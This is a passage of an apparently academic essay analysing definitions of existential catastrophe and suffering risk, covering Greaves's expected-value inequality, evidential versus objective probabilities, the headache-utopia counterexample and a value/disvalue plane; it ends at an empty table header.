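Definitions based on expected value judge an event by its prospects. An alternative, which Greaves considers reasonable, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, the takeover that leaves a small chance of escape has a probability of about 99 per cent of being an existential catastrophe, and nobody living under the regime can be sure that it is one. The risk of existential catastrophe would still depend on what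 people know beforehand.

The after-the-fact definition, however, has the odd consequence that a small good deed can be an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help someone across the road. The small delay affects when various people meet and have children, and so which people are born. A century later, one of those people establishes a permanent world dictatorship that would otherwise never have existed. Your help brought about an enormous loss of value, so it meets the definition.

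Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", though not necessarily wrong. It wouldn't justify spending anything to stop people from helping others cross the road, because refusing to help is just as likely to lead to a dictatorship by some unpredictable route.

One way to avoid the odd verdict is to count only losses that are part of the event itself. The deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, whereas the dictatorship is not part of the road crossing. But this restriction would also exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe, because most of the loss from early extinction or a permanent tyranny occurs long after the extinction or the takeover.

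Another way is to say that an event "brings about" a loss only if the causal chain is reasonably robust or predictable. The road crossing would then no longer count, because small changes in its circumstances would have led to a different future. But a definition that requires predictable losses already depends on what one could know beforehand, and Greaves thinks it may be more natural to use expected value from the start.

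It is also hard to say what an event brought about. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, asks how the consequences of an action differ from things that merely happen later. One answer is that they are the things that would not have happened if the person had acted differently. This compares actual history with an imagined one, and Hajek sees problems with such comparisons. Greaves's definition faces some of these problems too, because it also relies on what would happen if an event occurred.

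### The inequality

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not say what the "large fraction" is a fraction of. Suppose it is a fraction of the expected value of the universe, and that a distant alien civilisation that humanity will never contact enjoys 100 units of value. The takeover then reduces expected value from 160 to 100.6, a loss of only 37 per cent. But whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe should not depend on whether the aliens exist.

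Greaves solves this by measuring the loss against what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V, p) − E(V, p<sub>C</sub>) > α × [E(V, p) − E(V, p<sub>X</sub>)].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the value of each possible future.
- p is the set of probabilities that a particular evaluator assigns to those futures, on the evidence available at a particular time.
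- E(V, p) is the expected value of the future according to those probabilities.
- C is the event in question, and p<sub>C</sub> is the set of probabilities after one adjusts them on the supposition that C happens.
- X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and p<sub>X</sub> is the set of probabilities adjusted in the same way for X.
- α (alpha) is the fraction that counts as large. It is less than 1.

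The left-hand side is the expected loss from the event. The expression in brackets is the expected loss from immediate extinction, which Greaves equates with the expected value of humanity's future. In the example, the expected loss is 59.4 units from the takeover and 60 from extinction. If α is 0.9, the threshold is 54, and the loss from the takeover exceeds it. Adding the aliens raises every expected value by 100 but leaves the differences unchanged, so the takeover is classified the same way.

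Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent, but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The choice affects less extreme cases. A regime with a 20 per cent chance of escape would reduce the expected value from 60 to 12, a loss of 48. That is an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. She thinks the vagueness is desirable, since the concept is itself vague. (The inequality assumes that extinction would be very bad. If it wouldn't be, the threshold could be close to zero or even negative, and one would need another benchmark.)

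*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) raises a different worry about thresholds. If "unrecoverable" means only that recovery is very unlikely, humanity might already be in an unrecoverable state, because on some assumptions the present chance of early extinction is high enough to make the expected value low. Greaves's inequality avoids this result because it measures how much an event lowers the expected value, so a world with poor prospects need not have suffered a catastrophe. Arepo's broader point still holds, however. Setbacks differ by degrees in how much they reduce the chance of success, and anyone deciding which to prevent still has to estimate the size of each loss.

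The benchmark also makes it an empirical question whether the death of all humans would be an existential catastrophe. X is the end of all intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, and another such species might evolve after humans died out. In a 2024 commentary on Greaves, Vasco Grilo estimates the chance of this after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. He assumes that a new intelligent species would take 132 million years to evolve on average and the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that none would evolve in time is e<sup>−1000/132</sup>, or about 0.05 per cent. Grilo also expects such a species to be roughly as good as humanity, so he concludes that human extinction of this kind would very probably not be an existential catastrophe.

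The precise figure makes that conclusion look much more secure than it is. Grilo bases the average on a single case, the 66 million years between the dinosaurs' extinction and the present, and we know about that case only because it produced an intelligent species. If the true average were ten billion years, the same formula would give a 90 per cent chance that no successor evolved.

### What permanence adds

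Greaves finally prefers a definition on which an existential catastrophe causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value. The inequality doesn't require permanence, but she adds that condition to focus attention on realistic dangers and to exclude an imaginary case in which a vast but brief episode of suffering accounts for all the loss.

The dictatorship with the escape hatch can meet Bostrom's condition of permanence, even though it may turn out to be temporary, if the condition applies to expected welfare. At the moment of the takeover, expected welfare in every later century falls to about a hundredth of what it was before, even allowing for the small chance that the regime will fall. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) similarly treats lock-in as entry into a state that civilisation is "extremely unlikely to ever leave".

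### Bad news and bad events

The probabilities that Greaves adjusts on the supposition that an event happens are *evidential probabilities*. They measure how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, and they need not match anyone's actual degree of confidence. A bad day might make someone much more pessimistic about humanity's future without being an existential catastrophe.

Watching how these probabilities change over time won't work. Human extinction would leave nobody whose probabilities could change. A dictatorship might also become permanent in secret, while the evidence still favoured recovery. If people found out later, their estimate of the future's value would collapse only then, long after the damage was done.

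Greaves develops this last possibility in a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and humanity reasonably hopes to overthrow the regime within a lifetime. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Intuitively, humanity's *discovery* of the lock-in would not be an existential catastrophe, because it would only reveal one that had already happened.

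The obvious way to adjust the probabilities is *conditioning*, which means discarding every possibility where the event doesn't happen and rescaling the rest. Imagine 10,000 equally likely possibilities that fit humanity's evidence. The regime is permanent in 1,000 of them, which are worth 0. In the other 9,000, people will overthrow it, and their future is worth 60. The expected value is 54. Now suppose that in 500 of the 1,000 possibilities where the regime is permanent, people find documents proving it. In 9 of the other 9,000, they find equally convincing forgeries.

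The discovery rules out all but the 509 possibilities in which documents appear, and the regime is permanent in 500 of them. The expected value falls from 54 to about 1.1, a loss of 98 per cent, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves prefers a method called *counterfactual imaging*, which keeps all 10,000 possibilities. For each possibility in which the documents do not appear, we ask what would happen if they did, holding fixed everything they do not cause. The documents would not change whether the regime is permanent. If it is, people would know that it is, and if it isn't, they would have been fooled by a forgery.

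| Method | Regime is permanent | Regime can fall | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | 1,000 | 9,000 | 54 |
| Conditioning on the discovery | 500 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Imaging on the discovery | 1,000 | 9,000 | 54 |

If the discovery itself does no harm, such as making the resistance give up, imaging leaves the expected value unchanged, so the discovery is not an existential catastrophe.

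The objection that the regime probably would be permanent if people found such documents relies on what philosophers call a *backtracking* conditional, one that runs from a later event back to its likely causes. Backtracking is appropriate for learning from evidence but not for working out what an event would bring about.

The same distinction appears in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning therefore favours taking only the closed box, while imaging favours taking both, which Greaves regards as arguably the right choice.

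She doesn't think conditioning would lead to bad decisions about Secret lock-in. People plausibly couldn't make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely, so the odd label would not encourage them to avoid finding out. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's announcement was more concerned, objecting that if learning that a comet was about to hit the Earth counted as an existential catastrophe, people could apparently avoid one by not looking for comets. The reply was that the report had specified objective probabilities precisely to prevent such discoveries from counting as catastrophes.

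Imaging has its own complication, because the result depends on how one describes the event. In the example, the expected value was 60 before the takeover. Supposing only that "a dictatorship takes over" might reduce it to 54, since on humanity's evidence the regime will probably fall, and a 10 per cent loss is not an existential catastrophe. Supposing that "a dictatorship takes over and makes itself permanent" reduces it to 0. To get the verdict Greaves wants, one has to include the secret in the description.

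### Old catastrophes and objective chances

Using evidential probabilities also gives the wrong result for catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a dictatorship took over in 2010 and people have known since then that it is permanent, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover. Supposing in 2023 that the takeover happened therefore doesn't lower the expected value, so the inequality implies that it was not an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes".

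Her direct answer is that whether an event is an existential catastrophe is relative to a time. The takeover is not one relative to 2023, but it *was* one relative to the evidence people had before it happened, which is presumably what someone using the past tense means. This seems a natural reading of the question, but the evidence from before an event can be poor, and later knowledge may be needed to see how much value the event would destroy. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's announcement was told to assess past expected values in the light of present information. That can't mean all present information, because that would include the fact that the event happened, which was the source of the problem.

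Greaves also points to a similar puzzle in the philosophy of science. On the Bayesian account, evidence supports a theory by raising its probability. A fact scientists already know for certain can't raise a theory's probability, yet they often treat known facts as support for a new theory. Greaves reasons that this "problem of old evidence" must have some adequate answer, and that the same kind of answer should work for old catastrophes.

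The alternative is to use objective chances, which do not depend on what anyone knows. An existential catastrophe then occurs between two times if the expected value of humanity's future, calculated from the chances at each time, falls by more than the fraction α of its earlier value. The chances themselves change, so there is no need to suppose an event and adjust the probabilities for it. In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery drops when the regime becomes permanent, even though nobody outside the inner circle knows, and it doesn't drop further when others find out.

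This version also covers gradual decline. If the expected value fell by 5 per cent a year for fifty years, no single year's loss would come near the threshold, but about 92 per cent of the original value would be gone by the end. The decline over the fifty years would count as an existential catastrophe, and we would not need to identify a particular event as the cause.

It is hard to say what the objective chances are. Greaves takes them from the theories people use to describe the world on a larger scale than fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1 and the expected value never changes. Even then, there is a good sense in which a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads. In the same sense, John F. Kennedy could put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three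 and even". If such a war had meant certain extinction, the crisis would have lowered the expected value by between a third and a half. That is a very serious existential risk, but it would not be a catastrophe with α at 0.9.

But there are many such theories, including biology, psychology and the social sciences, and they may give different chances. Perhaps one level of description is the right one, or perhaps an event is a catastrophe only relative to a level. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because she finds this relativity unhelpfully complicated, but she accepts that people more troubled by old catastrophes might reasonably choose objective chances.

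### Potential as expected value

Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value. The value of the best future still possible is the wrong measure because it ignores how unlikely that future may be. In an endnote, Ord also considers a more promising measure, the expected value of the future *if humanity follows the best possible course of action*. This fits the ordinary idea that someone's potential is what they could achieve if they did their best.

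Greaves rejects the assumption that humanity, rulers included, will act as well as possible, because it excludes many existential catastrophes. Under a permanent dictatorship, for example, humanity is not expected to do anything like its best. Without the assumption, what remains is ordinary expected value, and Greaves thinks it is less confusing to use that term in the definition.

Her argument shows that a workable notion of potential needs probabilities, but equating lost potential with lost expected value obscures the difference between losing options and failing to use them. Suppose a new ideology makes people indifferent to the future without taking away any of their options. They could still build a flourishing civilisation, but they almost certainly won't. The expected value collapses, so on Greaves's view this is an existential catastrophe if the loss is permanent in her sense. In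 ordinary language, humanity is wasting its potential rather than losing it, a distinction that Convergence Analysis wants to preserve. Greaves could reply that the loss is equally large either way and that people have as much reason to prevent it. The remedies would still differ, because people who have lost interest need a reason to use their options rather than a way to recover them.

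## What counts as a suffering risk

A definition of suffering risk has to specify how much suffering is enough, which requires a point of comparison. Writers have compared the amount with past suffering on Earth, with the suffering we should expect in the future, and with the good in the same future. The choice of comparison matters most for futures with enormous, mostly happy populations, because in a large enough population even very rare misfortunes add up to more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

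### More than the Earth has seen

In his 2017 talk, Daniel defined a suffering risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", and added that it must vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann, of the Center for Reducing Suffering, used almost the same words in a 2022 book that Knutsson quotes. The definition requires both that the victims suffer severely and that the total suffering be vast, which correspond to severity and scope in Bostrom's grid.

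Daniel illustrates the difference with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A copy of a human mind, called Greta, runs on a small computer and refuses to work as a virtual butler. Her operator, Matt, speeds up time for her, so she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel says the story is not a suffering risk because, although Greta's suffering is severe, she is only one victim. It would become one if the same thing happened to a vast population of such minds.

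Factory farming is a harder case because the suffering it causes is both severe and very large in scale. DiGiovanni reports in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and was killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. If the number rose steadily, the total over those fifty years is about two trillion. Baumann (2018) nevertheless says in *A typology of s-risks* that animal agriculture does not qualify, because an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now.

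A baseline of "current suffering" differs from one of all the suffering that has ever existed, and the difference matters if wild animals count. Lukas Gloor's 2018 essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* describes a "business as usual" future, in which suffering stays on Earth and everything continues as it is today, and contrasts it with the cosmic disasters he is worried about. If that future lasted a billion years, farms would kill another 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> land animals at the present rate, about 35 million times as many as they have killed since 1970. The suffering in that future would vastly exceed all suffering so far if only people and farm animals count, but not if wild animals count too, because animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years and another billion would only roughly triple the total.

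One could exclude business as usual by requiring the suffering to be "cosmic", since all of it happens on one planet. Whether something counts as a suffering risk would then depend on where the suffering happens, and Greaves rejected location as a criterion for existential catastrophes.

Repeating Earth's level of suffering on many planets creates the opposite problem. One reader of the older definition asked about a future familiar from 1950s science fiction, in which a slightly more competent humanity settles many planets and makes each much like Earth. This seems to be a suffering catastrophe because the total suffering would be vast, yet nobody would have to be worse off than people are now. The reader thought such a future would fall far short of what is possible, but was unsure whether it would be unacceptable. That depends on how bad one thinks life on Earth already is, which the definition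 does not address.

### The headache utopia

The best-known counterexample is a utopia that fills a galaxy, where almost everyone's life is excellent but people still get a headache now and then. With enough inhabitants, the headaches add up to more suffering than in the Earth's whole history, so under a definition based only on total suffering, this utopia would be a suffering catastrophe.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, gave the example a rate of one headache a year for every 100 billion people. At that rate, the 10<sup>35</sup> happy future individuals that Althaus and Gloor imagined would have 10<sup>24</sup> headaches a year, or about ten trillion for every human being who has ever lived. Yet an individual who lived for a century would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of ever getting one.

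The critic complained that the definitions of the two risks do not match. An existential catastrophe has to be drastic relative to humanity's potential, so it is always important by the standards of the future it damages. A suffering catastrophe only had to be large by the standards of the Earth's past. If existential risk were defined in the same way, it would include any loss of welfare much greater than the Earth has seen so far, such as settling one star system fewer because the settlement of space was delayed by a few minutes. The critic called such losses "nano-x-risks". Losing one of 10<sup>20</sup> star systems clearly does not belong in the same category as being left with only 10<sup>9</sup>, or one in every 100 billion.

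The critic argued that even someone who cared only about suffering should almost ignore the headaches if there was a real chance of a future in which everyone was tortured, so the argument did not depend on giving happiness much weight. The critic wanted a word for bad futures that would let people say, without absurdity, that a future containing a suffering catastrophe is bad and not a utopia.

Another participant accepted this criticism but made a similar one of the term "existential risk". Its definition groups human extinction with permanent dystopia, although one is far worse than the other on suffering-focused views and on many others that do not treat happiness and suffering as symmetrical. The losses are similarly important only if we care a great deal about the good the future might have contained, and this participant thought the moral premises behind that concern were far from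 obvious.

Both complaints seem fair. A higher threshold would exclude the headaches, but no threshold for lost value can separate an empty universe from a miserable one, because both may have lost all their value. Distinguishing them requires measuring disvalue as well.

A third participant doubted that anyone had headaches in mind and suggested a more representative case, in which a hellish population exists alongside billions of times as many happy people. Some people who work on suffering risks hold "lexical" views, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering, and they would regard this future as terrible. The critic replied that the problem remains even for them, because a future in which one in every hundred or thousand beings was tortured would contain so much more of the worst suffering that it would dominate their decisions.

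Daniel and Baumann can exclude the original example because they require *severe* suffering, and an occasional headache is hardly severe. The shorter wording that *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes omits "severe", but restoring it doesn't help much. If one person in every 100 billion had a year of unbearable pain instead of a headache, the suffering would be severe, the total would still be astronomical, and nearly everyone would still live in a utopia. This future is more naturally called a catastrophe than the one with headaches, but many people would still prefer it to any future they think likely.

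### Why the definition changed

In a comment on *Venn diagrams*, Gloor gave two reasons why the Center on Long-Term Risk replaced the old wording. One was that calling the headache utopia a suffering risk seemed to imply that people should prevent the whole future. Nobody at the Center intended this, but over the years many people told Gloor and his colleagues that they found it off-putting.

Gloor's other reason was that the headaches would not be a plausible practical priority even for people who care above all about reducing long-term suffering. If such trivial cases count as suffering risks, people may conclude that suffering risks in general don't matter much. He wanted a definition under which suffering risks would rarely be negligible, even for people with other priorities. He allowed a possible exception for views that weigh a utopia and a dystopia equally. He also said that suffering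 risks might still prove negligible in practice for views without a strong focus on suffering, if very bad futures are unlikely enough or nobody can find a promising way to prevent them.

Gloor objects that the category no longer picked out what its users cared about, and that its name made the mistake worse. Neither reason shows that the old definition was incoherent. A chemist could define "poison" broadly enough to include water and still classify substances consistently.

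The Center still used the old wording in December 2019, with a note that it might soon change. It later put the new wording into older documents. The published text of Daniel's 2017 talk now begins with a definition added later, followed by the one he gave. DiGiovanni quotes the new definition and credits it to Althaus and Gloor's 2016 article, although that article originally used the old one.

### Suffering compared with expectations

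The new definition describes suffering risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. The baseline is now this expected value instead of past suffering on Earth.

To see the effect, let the suffering in the Earth's past be 1 unit. Suppose that the headache utopia has a 50 per cent chance of coming about and would contain 1,000 units of suffering. A hellish future has a 1 per cent chance and would contain 1,000,000. In the remaining 49 per cent of cases, there is no further suffering. Both of the first two futures greatly exceed the Earth's past. The expected suffering is

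0.5 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,500.

The utopia contributes 500 units of expected suffering and the hellish future contributes 10,000. Although the utopia is fifty times as likely, it accounts for less than 5 per cent of the total, so it is reasonable to say that its headaches are not significant.

However, that verdict depends on the hellish future. The following table shows what happens if the hellish future becomes less likely and a future without suffering becomes more likely by the same amount, while the utopia stays the same.

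| Chance of the hellish future | Expected suffering | Suffering in the utopia, as a multiple of expected suffering | Utopia's share of expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,500 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.7 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 600 | 1.7 | 83% |
| 0 | 500 | 2 | 100% |

If hell is impossible, the headaches are the only expected future suffering, so the utopia counts as a suffering risk again. The revision therefore excludes the headache utopia only as long as something much worse is likely enough. Oddly, it also means that people could turn the headaches into a suffering risk by preventing hell.

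This is to be expected in a list of priorities, where solving the largest problem moves the next one up, but it is less natural in a classification of outcomes. Two future historians could agree about everything that happened in the utopia and still disagree about whether it had been a suffering catastrophe, because they disagreed about how likely hell had been.

Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe has a similar feature, since it measures how much of the expected value of humanity's future an event destroys. But the new definition of suffering risk compares one possible source of suffering with the others, so a change in the chance of an unrelated disaster can by itself change whether that source counts as a suffering risk.

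### Two readings of "significant"

The last two columns of the table correspond to different readings of the definition. On one reading, an outcome's suffering is significant if the amount, S, is large compared with the expected total, E, so the measure is S/E. On the other, S is first multiplied by the outcome's probability, p, so the measure is pS/E, the outcome's share of the expected total. This share is never greater than S/E, because p is at most 1.

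A very unlikely future with extreme suffering can be an enormous suffering risk on the first reading and a negligible one on the other. If the example also included a future with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a billion units of suffering, that future would contain about 95,000 times the expected total if it happened, but it would add only 0.001 units to that total.

Gloor wanted to exclude things that could not be practical priorities, which favours the share. He has also said that the definition concerns the *expected* scope of suffering, meaning probability times magnitude. But when a reader asked him to confirm that the definition makes no claim about likelihood, he agreed that this was probably the best way to think of it. He added that the definition could not withstand much scrutiny and that he considered it a useful pointer.

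Another difficulty with using the share is that it depends on how finely one divides up the possible futures. Suppose the hellish future comes in 1,000 equally likely versions, each with different causes and victims. Each version contributes 10 units, or about 0.1 per cent of the total, which is much less than the headache utopia contributes. Hell would still be a suffering risk, so one has to group the versions together. The problem is not just theoretical, because Baumann thinks suffering risks may well have a broad range of sources, most of them still unknown. DiGiovanni acknowledges a similar problem, writing that if a few factors did not account for much of the expected suffering, one would not expect to find single events responsible for cosmically significant amounts.

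If an outcome must also contribute a significant share of expected suffering to count as a suffering risk, then suffering risks are important by definition to anyone who wants to reduce expected suffering and can do something about them. Daniel's earlier talk kept importance separate from the definition. It described suffering risks as the worst risks in scope and severity, and left open whether they were likely, neglected and preventable enough to deserve attention.

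### What the expectation includes

If "bring about" means raising expected suffering significantly, a disaster that is already nearly certain does not count as a suffering risk. Suppose a hellish future containing 1,000,000 units of suffering has a 99 per cent chance of happening, and the alternative contains no suffering. Expected suffering is already 990,000 units, so the arrival of the hellish future raises it by only 10,000, or about 1 per cent.

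One reader of the new definition pointed this out and suggested comparing the suffering if the event happens with the suffering if it doesn't. The difference is then 1,000,000 units, slightly more than the expected total, and hell counts. The same reader also suggested comparing the event with the suffering expected from *other* causes, which some may find more intuitive. Either repair works here, but the published wording does not choose between them. (Greaves's problem of old catastrophes has the same source.)

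The Center narrows the expectation to "action-relevant" suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. Without this restriction, distant suffering could make every risk that people can do something about look negligible by comparison. Suppose an unreachable part of the universe is certain to contain a billion units of suffering. The hellish future's share of the total would fall from 95 per cent to about 0.001 per cent, although people would have just as much reason to prevent it. Greaves's benchmark similarly excludes unreachable aliens from the assessment of existential catastrophes.

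It is also unclear whether any absolute threshold remains. Suppose humanity will never leave the Earth and people expect only 0.01 units of further suffering, nearly all of it from one possible war. The war would be highly significant relative to that expectation, but it would involve far less suffering than the Earth has already seen. Gloor's own explanation requires suffering to be both astronomical in scope and significant compared with other sources, so on his account the new definition keeps a version of the old threshold and adds a second condition. This excludes the war. Someone who read only the sentence defining "significant" might reasonably think that the comparison with expected suffering had replaced the threshold.

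### Futures that are negative on balance

Some people use the term more strictly, for suffering that outweighs everything good in the future. In an online thread called *question about terminology for lesser x risks and s risks*, Laura Leighton asked what to call a risk of suffering that deserves attention but might not be astronomical, and gave the factory farming of aliens as a hypothetical example. A researcher who had worked on suffering risks replied that even they had no perfectly clear definition, but that they generally used the term for astronomical suffering that was "enough to make the value of the future negative".

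On this account, the alien farms become a suffering risk once the aliens' suffering outweighs the positive value in the lives of other future beings. The researcher suggested calling risks below that point "catastrophic suffering risks". Leighton found it odd that adding "catastrophic" should make the term refer to a less serious risk. She also asked whether a suffering risk in the stricter sense meant a future so awful that human extinction would be preferable, and the researcher thought this was a natural threshold.

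In the notation introduced earlier, the condition is that V − kD is less than zero. This correctly excludes the headache utopia, whose value is vast and whose disvalue is comparatively tiny, but it also excludes cases that people who work on suffering risks want to include. Gloor describes an astronomically large population in which 99 per cent of individuals are very well off and 1 per cent suffer greatly, and he counts the suffering as a suffering risk. If each fortunate individual adds one unit of value and each unfortunate one adds one unit of disvalue, this future is negative on balance only when k is greater than 99. Knutsson likewise says that the term generally includes mixed outcomes, as long as they contain vast severe suffering.

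A more basic objection to using the balance is that a future could stop being a suffering catastrophe without any improvement for its victims, if the number of happy people in another galaxy doubled. The additional happy people might be a good reason to prefer the larger future overall, but they are a strange reason to say that the catastrophe of suffering is gone. The stricter usage is about whether the future is worth having at all, which is a different question.

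The researcher did not think much depended on the threshold for suffering risk, because a risk just below it should be treated the same as one just above it. Existential risk seemed different to the researcher because it has a sharp boundary where recovery becomes impossible. But that boundary matters less than the comparison suggests. Greaves's example of a dictatorship with an escape hatch shows that a civilisation may have a 1 per cent chance of recovery, and nothing dramatic changes when that chance falls to zero.

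### Disvalue other than suffering

All the definitions so far count only suffering. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* introduces a wider term, "downside risk", for events that would bring about disvalue of any kind at cosmically significant scales. Gloor mentions that some moral views also regard inequality and the violation of people's preferences as bad. The original version of his essay, which Knutsson quotes, defined the term using "vastly unprecedented scales" instead, so Gloor revised this definition as well as that of suffering risk.

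In an interstellar society, a small caste could own everything and decide how everybody else lives, while everyone is content. If nobody suffers, this is not a suffering catastrophe on any of the definitions. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself could still call it a downside catastrophe, because the inequality extends across an astronomical population. Someone who thinks only suffering is bad would see nothing bad in this society. They would not need the wider term, because every downside risk they recognised would also be a suffering risk.

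The wider term is useful because it lets people include bad things without calling them all suffering. However, people have to agree on which things are bad before they can agree on which futures qualify. The narrower category is easier to agree on because nearly everyone accepts that suffering is bad, other things being equal.

### How the suffering might come about

Baumann divides suffering risks into incidental, agential and natural ones, according to their causes. The categories do not depend on which threshold one chooses.

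An *incidental* suffering risk is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The people or machines responsible may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may dislike it but not enough to choose an alternative. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, since farmers want to produce meat cheaply and the animals suffer as a side effect. DiGiovanni gives the example of future agents who force astronomical numbers of digital minds to do the computing work of an intergalactic civilisation.

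In an *agential* suffering risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose, for example out of sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge. DiGiovanni also includes suffering that one side in a conflict inflicts as a tactic, even if neither side wants it for its own sake. By that standard, Matt's treatment of Greta would be agential if it happened on a cosmic scale, because he uses her suffering to break her will. Experiments are harder to classify. Baumann counts harmful research on sentient simulations as incidental, but some researchers might need their subjects to be in pain in order to learn anything.

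A *natural* suffering risk involves no powerful agents. For example, wild animals might suffer on many planets from hunger, disease and predators, as they do on Earth. If humans spread wildlife to those planets, Baumann would class the suffering as incidental.

He admits that "risk" may be the wrong word if the natural suffering already exists, but uses it for the possibility that people will fail to reduce such suffering when they could. Gloor similarly distinguishes suffering risks "by action" from those "by omission", and thinks the latter unlikely because the observable universe appears to be empty. Baumann also considers natural suffering risks less worrying than the others. DiGiovanni is more cautious, because a lack of visible civilisations does not rule out animals that suffer. The Milky Way alone may have billions of planets that could support life.

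## Drawing both definitions on a plane of value and disvalue

Writers have previously pictured the overlap between existential and suffering catastrophes only in yes-or-no terms. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* uses overlapping circles. The wiki entry *Risks of astronomical suffering* uses a two-by-two table that divides existential risks by whether they involve extinction and whether they involve vast suffering. Neither shows amounts, so a future just over a threshold looks the same as one far beyond it. The table also covers only existential risks, so it has no cell for a future that contains vast suffering but keeps most of its value.

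A graph with total value on one axis and total disvalue on the other would show the amount of each. Nobody seems to have published one for whole futures, so this section constructs it from the definitions. The closest models cover less than a whole future. *Utilitarianism Without Trade-Offs* (2012), a draft blog post, gives each action a benefit and a harm on separate scales. The blogger moridinamael, in *A Simple Two-Axis Model of Subjective States* (2018), plots a person's state of mind by its joy and its suffering. Someone with a headache who is enjoying a friend's visit has a good deal of both, and the headache doesn't negate the joy. Pfhorrest, a contributor to an online philosophy forum, also drew enjoyment and suffering as separate axes, and put nonexistence where both are zero.

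### The axes and the exchange rate

Let P be the total value in a future and D its total disvalue, neither of which can be negative. (P, for "positive", replaces the V in the formula V − kD because some writers use V for the net total.) Every possible future is then a point (P, D), with more value further to the right and more disvalue higher up.

Both are totals over the whole of a future. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve of how valuable things are at each moment. For the plane, one would draw separate curves for the good and the bad and take the area under each. A point therefore doesn't show when things happen, and a short period of horror can have the same D as a long period of moderate misery. D also combines severity with scope, so anyone who follows Daniel in requiring *severe* suffering would have to count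 only the severe part when checking a future against the suffering threshold.

The units are arbitrary, so the reference future, a very good future with no suffering, can be placed at (100, 0). Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it is to achieve a very good future, sets its scale similarly, with extinction at 0 and a "best feasible" future at 1. It counts a future as best feasible if it is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of what might happen.

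The net value is P − kD, where the size of the exchange rate k depends on the units. Halving the unit of disvalue would double every D and halve k without changing anyone's moral opinions. The exchange rate therefore has a moral meaning only if the units are specified, for example by letting one unit of value and one unit of disvalue stand for experiences of equal length and intensity.

With those units, k = 1 implies that creating a joy matters as much as preventing an equally intense pain. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering and happiness*, quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld that challenges this. Surgeons give patients anaesthetics to spare them agony. Suppose a harmless drug could give people an equally intense joy. Mayerfeld finds it quite clear that supplying the drug would be less important than supplying the anaesthetic. If he is right, and if a single rate applies,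 k is above 1. Vinding adds that it is not obvious what it means to call a joy and a pain "similarly intense", so the units are also open to dispute. The example below uses k = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The two boundaries

Suppose a future is a suffering catastrophe if it contains more than 20 units of disvalue. On the plane, these are the futures above the horizontal line D = 20. Adding happy people moves a future to the right but never brings it below the line. The line is fixed in this example, but on the Center on Long-Term Risk's newer definition, its height would depend on how much suffering people should expect, so it would move whenever that expectation changed.

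The boundary for existential catastrophes follows from Greaves's suggestion that a catastrophe destroys more than 90 per cent of what immediate extinction would destroy. She applies this to events and expected values, but one can apply the same fraction to finished futures. The reference future has a net value of 100 and an empty universe has a net value of 0, so extinction loses 100 units. Another future is an existential catastrophe if it loses more than 90:

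100 − (P − kD) > 90, or P − kD < 10.

A threshold of one tenth also fits Forethought's *Supplement*, which describes an existential catastrophe as a "near-total loss of value". At k = 1, the boundary is the line D = P − 10, which starts on the horizontal axis at P = 10 and rises with a slope of 1. Existential catastrophes lie above and to the left of this line.

The line slopes because disvalue counts against a future's worth. If potential meant only the good things a future could contain, the boundary would be a vertical line at P = 10. A future at (50, 60) would then not get the label but an empty universe would, even though the empty universe is better at k = 1. The slope is 1/k, so a larger k flattens the line and more futures with a lot of suffering get the label.

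The reference future is a choice too. Someone who used the expected net value of humanity's future as the benchmark, and estimated it at 60, would lower the threshold from 10 to 6. No line on the plane can represent the part of Bostrom's definition that counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, whatever follows it, because futures with and without extinction can share a point. Torres's uploaded extremists, who kill everyone and then live happily in space, might end up at the same point as a humanity that flourished.

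### Four futures and four regions

Four futures show how the boundaries work. One of them, a mixed future, comes from Daniel, who imagines a universe three-quarters full of happiness and one-quarter full of suffering.

| Future | P | D | Net value (k = 1) | Existential catastrophe? | Suffering catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
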